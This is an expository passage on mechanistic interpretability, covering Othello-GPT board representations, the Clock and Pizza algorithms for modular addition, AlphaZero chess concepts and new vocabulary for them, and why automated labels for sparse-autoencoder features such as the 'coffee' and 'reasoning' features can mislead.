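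The "empty" direction could also be called "not yet played". Nanda and colleagues found that it points almost opposite to a signal in the first layer that records which squares somebody has played on. The original network was trained only on ordinary Othello, where a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there (apart from the central four, which are never empty), so both names fit equally well. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used a variant in which trapped discs disappear, so a square can become empty again. Linear probes could still read "empty" in this game. In networks trained on both games, directions found with the ordinary game could alter the network's internal board in the variant almost as effectively as the variant's own directions. "Empty" seems the better name in those networks.

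### What "mine" can mean to a network that takes no side

"Black" is a poor label if it refers to a colour, because every list of moves would stay the same if the players swapped colours, including the four starting discs. Hazineh and colleagues describe white as moving first, which makes no difference to the network. The serious alternative to "mine" is "belongs to the player who made the first move".

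Papineau's rule for finding content, which asks what must be true for a consumer's response to succeed, rules out this rival. The consumers are the later layers, which respond to the network's internal state for C4 by making some moves more probable and others less. Training shaped that response because it led to correct predictions, and the predictions are correct if the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move. If the disc belongs to the first player, the same response is right before odd-numbered moves and wrong before even-numbered ones. The rule also allows for error, since the network can represent C4 as "mine" when the disc there is the opponent's.

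The experiments support no richer meaning for "mine" than "belongs to the player about to move". A person who calls a disc "mine" is usually on one side for the whole game and wants that side to win. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so a disc that is never flipped still alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the turn changes. The random games involved no attempt to win, and training rewarded the network for predicting moves, regardless of who benefited from them. A referee trying to guess each player's next move would also need to know whose disc was whose, without having any discs of his own. Lee and colleagues label the states "current" and "opponent", which avoids suggesting a self.

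Even "mine" may be slightly too rich a description. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number was odd or even. However, a player with no legal move misses a turn, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) explain in *From States to Dynamics*, and then black plays the even-numbered moves. From that point, a network that only counted moves would get every owner wrong. Games with a missed turn could therefore show whether the network's state follows the player whose turn it is or only the move count.

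### A board or many local rules?

One objection is that the network may have only a large collection of rules that each deal with a few squares, rather than a general representation of the board. Cao and colleagues summarise some of the evidence. Lin and colleagues (2024) called what the network learned a "bag of heuristics". They found a neuron that activates after a move that traps discs and flips those discs in the network's representation of the board. Singh and colleagues described individual neurons using logical rules about the squares, and found that the neurons for the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

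The network could be using local rules of this kind to compute the board, so they are consistent with the claim that it represents the board. Simple excitation and inhibition also produce the responses of the toad's T5-2 cells, and nobody concludes from this that the cells represent nothing.

The objection is stronger if the rules predict legal moves without using the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the second half of the game, when the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours. But changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage. Measured against the legal moves on the changed board, the predictions averaged 0.11 errors, compared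 with 1.99 without the intervention, so the network may use both methods.

Training on real games gives worse results than training on random ones. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on such games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. They also found that replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of the games it produced invalid. A state that depends on how the discs got there as well as where they are is a poor candidate for a representation of the board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem, so the case for "mine" is stronger for that network.

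*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including some much larger than Othello-GPT. After training on the full set of random games, the models made an illegal prediction less than 0.1% of the time when predicting one move. When they predicted two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of attempts failed. If the second move had been as easy as the first, the failure rate would have been below 0.2%. This suggests that the models had trouble updating the position after their own moves, even though they could find a legal next move from a given list of moves.

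Cao and colleagues looked for the game's rules in Othello-GPT. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could classify illegal moves by whether they were on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal for the other player. The researchers left for later work the question of whether changing these states changes what the network does. So "illegal move" still names only something that can be decoded from the network, as "black" did before Li and colleagues intervened.

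### Whether the states are about a board

The vectors that Lee and colleagues found for the board's squares lie on a curved surface, with the rows and columns in order. Structural accounts base content on this kind of correspondence between relations. Yuan and Søgaard also found correspondences between different networks, whose activations were between 69% and 97% similar after being aligned with a linear map. They take this as strong evidence that the models learned the board. But the models were all trained on the same kind of lists of moves, so the similarity might only reflect the lists.

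In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) argues that correspondences are too common to establish content on their own. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids. Williams also requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. He takes training to determine what counts as success, so for a network trained only to predict the next symbol, success means assigning high probability to the symbols that are likely to come next.

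For language models, this makes it hard to show that a state is about the world rather than about text. Williams imagines that the capital of Poland moves to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the most probable next word.

Williams does not discuss Othello, but his conditions are easier to meet there. The interventions show that later layers are sensitive to the states of the squares and to how they line up. The random games contain only legal moves, so the position determines which symbols can come next, and a network that tracks the position will predict them well. Williams also proposes distinguishing between rival correspondences by altering each one and seeing which affects success. Li and colleagues' unreachable boards come close to such a test. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards,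 so the network could not have taken the right continuation from a memorized sequence, yet its predictions fitted the altered board. Rules about a few squares at a time could still explain the result.

The position may not have to be a position on a board. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the symbols for the squares scrambled. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03. After a rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. The network had learned the same structure twice, from how each move limits the moves that can follow.

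Two clerks could take turns stamping files in 64 drawers under rules that match Othello's exactly. Their records could be the same lists, and training on them would produce the same weights, as in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a second language with the same sentences as English. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes explicit that the people who use the lists connect each symbol with a square by convention. If history or surroundings help fix content, the network's states can still be about Othello rather than drawers, because the lists were about Othello. But a computer program played all 20 million of the random games, so even this history contains positions and players' turns but no physical board or discs.

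## Internal variables without a ready word: modular addition and chess

Researchers studying Othello-GPT were choosing between two ordinary words, "black" and "mine", but some internal states have no ordinary word. A network may compute a quantity that people can only write as a formula, or favour a kind of chess plan that grandmasters have never named.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Days of the week work like this, with a modulus of 7. If Sunday is 0, then Friday is 5, and four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7, or Tuesday. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It received two numbers, a and b, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary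 symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right while failing on the others, as if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

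1. The input weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b. Adding 1 to a number moves its point round the circle by the angle w.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the two points, using identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
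3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Suppose the modulus is 7 and there is one frequency, k = 1, so that w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives

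cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

which is the point for 2. The scores for 5 + 4 peak there:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9 − c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With a modulus of 113, the points are so close together that the best wrong answer on any one circle scores 0.998, so the network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so a wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

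### Evidence that the network uses the formula

The weights fit this description closely. The ones that connect the hidden units to the answers are almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. If the description is right, the strength of the cosine direction for k = 14 should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues found that its two largest terms were

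44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times the first identity in step 2. Across the ten directions, the predicted term alone accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation.

They also measured how changing the network's activations and final scores affected its performance. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formula's values had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network noticeably worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss (a measure of error) by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden units' activations made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

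This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the formula describes the input weights, the intermediate quantities and how the output weights use them, and it predicts what happens when someone deletes a part. But working it out took a lot of manual effort, even though the network was very small and people already understood the task completely.

### The same answers from a different procedure

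Networks that place numbers on a circle can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and called the procedure above the Clock. They then fixed the attention heads to give every position the same weight. The network still learned to add perfectly, but by a different method, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the points for a and b and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. For one circle, the score for answer c is

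|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, which is irrelevant to the answer, and the second is the Clock's score. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, and the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the Pizza gives the two sums the same scores, even though their answers differ.

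Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by leaving the network with one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with its most important circle alone and 91.4% with three circles, because each circle handles some sums poorly that others can handle well.

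Most of the networks they trained had no clean circles. Of the transformers that answered every test pair correctly, 34% of those with one layer passed their strict test for circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the researchers left open how these networks add. So "angle on a circle" describes only some of the networks that have learned this task.

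McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

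A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up in this way, but numbers that lie close together on a circle still form approximate groups. On the circle for k = 14, neighbouring numbers differ by 8, so 32, 40, 48, 56 and 64 form one group. According to McCracken and colleagues, a hidden unit responds when the answer is in its group, and combining groups from different circles singles out the answer. They found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

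Zhong and colleagues are still right that the procedures differ, since they make different mistakes when reduced to one circle. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues also better describe what a single hidden unit responds to, and there is no ordinary word for "close to 48 in steps of 8, modulo 113".

A mathematical description can itself be badly chosen. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found all the frequencies at once, which suggested that networks multiply in a less intelligible way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, whose input weights look simple once each number is replaced by an exponent. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

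| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 5 by 4 modulo 7, we add their exponents. The sum is 5 + 4 = 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the third power of 3 is 6 modulo 7, which matches 5 × 4 = 20 modulo 7. Multiplication becomes addition on a circle of exponents. Both ways of analysing the weights preserve all the information in them, as "black" and "mine" did in Othello once the move number was known, but only one matches the format the network uses.

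### What the quantities mean for the network

The network learned to use these quantities during training. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the scores at different points in training and measured the network's loss on the pairs it had trained on. The network did not depend on the frequencies for roughly the first 1,400 passes. It depended on them increasingly over the next 8,000, although its answers to new pairs were still poor. Those answers improved only once weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had removed most of what the network had memorised.

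Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the term "principled understanding" for when a network stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. This criterion makes no reference to experience. They also report a proposed test for representation: a state must help cause the relevant behaviour, and the system must use that state in a way that explains the system's success. The cosines and sines of w(a + b) pass this test about as clearly as any internal state found so far.

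Papineau's rule gives a fairly clear answer about what they represent. In the modulo 7 example, the consumer is the set of output weights, which respond to the point (−0.22, 0.97) by favouring the answer 2. That response succeeds if a + b leaves the remainder 2, so this is what the state represents. If noise moved the point towards the one for 3, the state would be wrong. "Angle" describes the vehicle, not the content. Millière and Buckner distinguish the two when they describe the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations.

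The rule also distinguishes the direction of the Pizza network's combined point, which depends on the sum, from the point's distance from the centre, which depends on the gap between a and b. A probe could read that distance, and changing it would change the scores. But no correct answer depends on the distance matching the gap, so the rule gives no reason to think the distance represents the gap.

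"Remainder" and "number" still suggest more than the network has learned. The network doesn't count anything, and one trained on addition modulo 7 could equally be adding days of the week. The training data also doesn't determine which number each symbol stands for. If we double every number modulo 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and every other sum in the table stays true as well. Modulo 113, there are 112 ways of renumbering the symbols that leave the whole table correct, and only zero stays the same in all of them. A certain symbol stands for 5 because the researchers decided that it does, much as a convention connects Othello-GPT's symbols with squares.

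The mathematics provides almost everything needed to predict the network's answers. A sum of five weighted cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the real scores with this sum lowers the loss. Someone who had never seen a clock could predict the answers from the formula, so the circle is an aid to the reader. That fits Egan's view that the mathematical content provides the explanation and everyday descriptions are a gloss. But as with the brain-damaged frog, we can't tell from a description of the mechanism which responses are errors. Here, the standard for what counts as an error comes from the network's training on addition.

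### Chess plans without names

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for concepts that people already had. They found many strong correspondences, although the network had never seen a human game. Because this method starts from human concepts, it can't find a concept that people lack.

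Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts. They had posted a first version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network encodes it as a direction in the activations of one layer. To find a direction, they started from a position and took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, together with some worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

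v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the list in a worse one. In other words, the direction had to be stronger wherever play was going as AlphaZero preferred. (For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.) Many vectors can pass one comparison, so they added worse lines that branched off at later moves, and they chose the vector whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

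The researchers then filtered the directions for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they compared the network's activations for AlphaZero's own games with its activations for games between human grandmasters. They kept directions containing information found only in AlphaZero's games. To test teachability, they gave another AI agent, which did not have the concept, positions that exemplified it, and kept the direction if the agent then improved faster at playing such positions.

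In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most strong players would capture a pawn or piece on that side with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but only this plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept "roughly" as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, and say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

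The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples instead of words. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in positions selected for a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried further positions. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often after studying its moves than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

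With only four players, all of them would improve by luck one time in 16, even if each was as likely to get worse as to get better. Each player was compared only with their own earlier results, so practice could explain some of the gain. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to expect slow, surprising moves from AlphaZero, without learning the particular concept. A stricter test would include positions for a concept they had not studied, to check whether they improved less on those.

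The study is also stronger evidence about the examples than about the direction. If an AI agent and a grandmaster can both learn from a set of positions, the positions probably share something worth learning. But neither kind of teaching changes anything inside AlphaZero, so it can't show that AlphaZero uses that direction when it chooses a move. The novelty filter is limited too, because it measures human play through AlphaZero's own network. A direction can pass the filter even if some player once had the idea but never got to use it in the sampled games.

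The vector v is exact, and anyone who runs AlphaZero's network can use it to score any position. But unlike the formula for modular addition, it leaves something out, namely what a player at a board should look for. The examples show this to some extent, and a good word might convey it better.

### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who co-wrote both AlphaZero studies, has also argued for inventing words for concepts that lack them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. They discuss a unit in a language model that its discoverers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine",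 as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, and the new word's list is the only part of the model the researchers train. In a first demonstration, they taught the model one word for a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another for the model's own idea of a good answer. People can use these words in ordinary sentences and combine them, as English speakers combined "house" and "boat" into "houseboat".

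Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method further by training new words on examples of flattery, incorrect answers and other qualities. They found that using a word in a prompt could increase or reduce that quality in the model's answers. They also asked the model what the words meant, and it explained the one for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They checked such explanations by putting them into prompts and measuring whether they had the intended effect on the model's answers.

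Some explanations worked although they made no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have similar effects on the model. They are a real discovery about the model, but they weaken the check because an explanation can change the model's behaviour in the right way and still mislead anyone who reads it. The experiments also dealt with flattery and wrong answers, which people already had words for. They show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model, which is easier than conveying a model's unfamiliar concept to people.

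One might object that a new word only hides a failure to understand. If researchers named AlphaZero's cross-board plan "zelling", a player told that a position called for zelling would be no wiser, and the name might give the impression that somebody had explained the move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept part of this, since they distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. They reply that a familiar word can hide ignorance just as well, and less visibly, because a word like "sentiment" seems to explain what the neuron does, while an invented word leaves that question open.

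That defence works only if people go on to answer the question. A word such as "zelling" would be useful if players who had learned it could pick out new positions that called for the plan, reject ones that merely looked similar, and agree with one another about which were which. The four grandmasters had begun to do the first of these without a word for the plan. In modular addition, a new word for cos(w(a + b)) would be harmless but hardly useful, because we can already tell from the formula when the quantity is high, what it does next, and what would happen if we removed it.

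## Naming language-model features from the text that activates them

Schut and colleagues had no words for the directions they found in AlphaZero's network. Directions in language models usually do have names, but other language models write them, because researchers have extracted hundreds of thousands of directions, far more than people could examine. Neuronpedia, a public website, displays many of these features with their labels, and often no person has checked whether a label is right.

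### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one layer. The language model has a list of activations x for each token (a word or part of a word), and the autoencoder learns to build an approximation x̂ of that list from feature activations f₁ to fₙ. A common form of training minimises

   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

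The first term of the training loss is the error in the approximation. The second penalizes every active feature, so typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any one token. Researchers then run a large collection of text through the language model and save the passages on which each feature is most active. They show some of these passages to another language model, the explainer, and ask it to describe what the passages have in common. A third model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

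Suppose the explainer has written "references to coffee", and the researchers score this label on two short passages:

| Token | Barista | pours | fresh | coffee | Mourners | carry | the | coffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95, an excellent score, on the first passage alone and 0.62 on the two together. The feature and the label are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of passages.

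Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of scoring in 2023, before sparse autoencoders were common. They used GPT-4 to label individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or more. Labeling was difficult partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short description fits it. Researchers later applied the same procedure to autoencoder features, which they hoped would each respond to one thing.

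### Why a high score can mislead

Two labels that make the same predictions about every sampled passage get the same score, even if they differ greatly on other passages. Suppose a feature responds to any word beginning with "coff", and that 99% of the passages that activate it are about coffee and 1% are about coffins. If the explainer sees 20 of these passages, chosen at random, the chance that none mentions a coffin is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The explainer will probably label the feature "coffee", and the passages used for scoring will probably fit that label. Choosing the passages that activate the feature most strongly, instead of random ones, can make this worse, because they may all be similar.

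Researchers knew about this danger early on. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to stand for different things depending on which dataset supplied the sentences used to interpret it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested labels that OpenAI had produced with GPT-4 and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence scores.

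A stricter test asks a language model to write new text that fits the label, and then checks whether the text activates the feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on only ten features per layer. For layer 23 of the model Qwen3-4b, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.65 for predicting activations on existing text but only 0.09 for producing new text that activated the feature. One label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not respond to "won't" or "don't", and further tests showed that it responded to "can't". The label fit the sampled passages because "can't" is a negative contraction, but it was much too broad.

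*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three larger models. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16% and 38% on the test with new text, depending on the model and layer. For example, one feature's label mentioned coding syntax and web development. When a model wrote a sentence about HTML buttons to match the label, the feature did not activate, but it responded strongly to a sentence about the programming language Dart.

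### "Coffee" and "coffin"

The "coff" feature is a real example from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

Some labels worked well. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee words in German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

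Feature 30028 in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as on "coffee shop". Researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which the model normally continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead. It could still write about the burial, so suppressing the feature seems to have removed the word "coffin" but not the idea of one.

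"Words beginning with 'coff'" fits these results better than "coffee" does. Layer 29 is also close to the model's output, so "say 'coff'" may be an even better name, just as "say dog" might be a better name for the unit in the image classifier.

Several other labels failed in similar ways:

| Label | Layer and feature | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | 18, 6893 | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
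| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | 18, 14711 | Also active on "exposure" in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | 18, 7546 | Active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | 15, 3179 | Active on over 96% of all tokens |

Ronge and colleagues argue that features for strings such as "coff" undermine the case for this kind of interpretability, because its aim was to find human concepts. That seems too strong. A language model has to produce strings of letters, so some of its internal states may well concern spelling. People could understand a label that mentioned the spelling, so the error lies in the label. The researchers also chose their examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail.

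A label can also be true without helping anyone choose between features. Layer 18 had five features whose labels mentioned coffee, including one for "cafés and coffee culture" and one for coffee's "cultural significance". For each feature, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that its label seemed to fit best. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five cases. Across all the layers, they found more than 150 features with coffee in their labels. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but they responded to different parts of a passage and had different effects when amplified.

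### Features for reasoning, or for the words that go with it

A label for an abstract activity, such as reasoning, is harder to check because the activity usually comes with characteristic words. People reasoning in writing tend to use phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider". A feature that responds only to those phrases will still be active on most written reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that a common method would select as reasoning features. The method compares a feature's activation on text that contains reasoning with its activation on text that doesn't. They measured the difference with Cohen's d:

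d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The reasoning text was worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions. The other text came mostly from the web. The two kinds of text differ in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning, much as most of the dog photographs, unlike the others, also showed a lawn. The researchers took the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They used six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families.

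For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. This range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. For large effects alone (d of at least 0.8), the range is 23% to 66% for the three main models.

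The researchers further examined 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. They asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and it counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase of a passage that had strongly activated the feature, with the same reasoning in different words, and it counted as a miss if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum.

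None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook ("We are given").

Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might favour such cues. In a simplified model of step 1, where the autoencoder already has all the right directions, it reduces the strength of each direction by λ/2 and sets anything weaker to zero. Suppose a cue such as "wait" has a strength of 1 in a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning varies so much between passages that it is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. The squared strengths add up to 1 for both, so they contribute equally to the activations. If λ/2 is 0.2, the autoencoder keeps the cue at 0.8 and sets the rest to zero. Real autoencoders are more complicated, but the example shows how one could end up with a feature for "wait" and none for reasoning.

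The toad's T5-2 cells would also fail this test as prey detectors, because they have false alarms and misses, so one could object that the test was too strict. But the argument for "prey" was based on what the toad does when the cells fire, and nobody has given a comparable argument that these features mean "reasoning". When the researchers amplified three of the features, the model's scores on mathematics and science questions fell or stayed the same.

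The results show that a large difference in a feature's activation between two collections of text is poor evidence for labeling the feature "reasoning". Language models may still have internal states that track reasoning, because the tests examined one feature at a time and such a state might be spread over many.

### The patch where "Despair" was most active

Looking at where a feature is most active can also mislead. Vision transformers, a type of image network, divide a picture into square patches and compute a list of activations for each. People usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active.

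Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained autoencoders on the layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used image network. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. They worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each patch of the original picture had contributed to that activation. This is feature attribution in the other sense, as in the heat map of the lawn, but applied to an internal feature instead of the final answer. A region showing spilled pills contributed most. According to the researchers, the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

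This can happen because transformers move information between patches. By the later layers, the activations at the floor patch also depend on the rest of the picture. To check their method, the researchers started with a blank image and added the original image's patches one at a time. Adding the patches in order of estimated contribution restored the features' activations much better than adding the most active patches first.

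The researchers also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14% were most active somewhere other than the region that caused the activation. Before layer 9, hardly any were. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements were subjective, but the increase in later layers is what one would expect if information spreads from patch to patch.

Someone who saw only the most active patch might have called the feature "floor". "Despair" is much better, but it may still be too broad. If the feature activates only when both pills and a frown are present, a picture of someone weeping at a graveside would not activate it. Knowing which part of a picture caused the activation rules out some names but does not determine the right one. Language models also move information between positions, so the token on which a feature is most active may not be the one that explains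 its activity.

### From "cat" to "cute"

All of these labels describe what activates a feature. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed also describing what the feature does to the model's output. One way is to calculate from the model's weights which words the feature's direction promotes, and another is to amplify the feature and see which words become more likely. They found that combining the input and output descriptions gave a more faithful account of a feature than either alone.

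Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, keep the descriptions separate. They imagine a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and that, when amplified, makes the model more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely". "Cat-related feature" and "cute-related feature" would each be half right. Their method produces three descriptions:

- input: words for cats
- output: affectionate words
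- functional: when the text mentions cats, the feature makes affectionate language more likely

To score the input description, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that shouldn't, perhaps about dogs. If A is the share of the first group that activate it and B is the share of the second group that don't, the score is

2AB / (A + B)

If 9 out of 10 cat prompts activate the feature and 7 out of 10 dog prompts don't, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 1.6 = 0.79. A description as broad as "animals" would score poorly, because many prompts that fit it wouldn't activate the feature.

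A description's output score rises when it covers words the feature promotes and falls when it covers words the feature suppresses. Suppose amplifying the feature raises the model's score for "cute" by 2, for "lovely" by 1.5 and for "the" by 0.5, and lowers the score for "fierce" by 0.4. The description "affectionate words" covers 3.5 of the total increase of 4, so it scores 3.5/4 = 0.88. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (3.5 − 0.4)/4 = 0.78.

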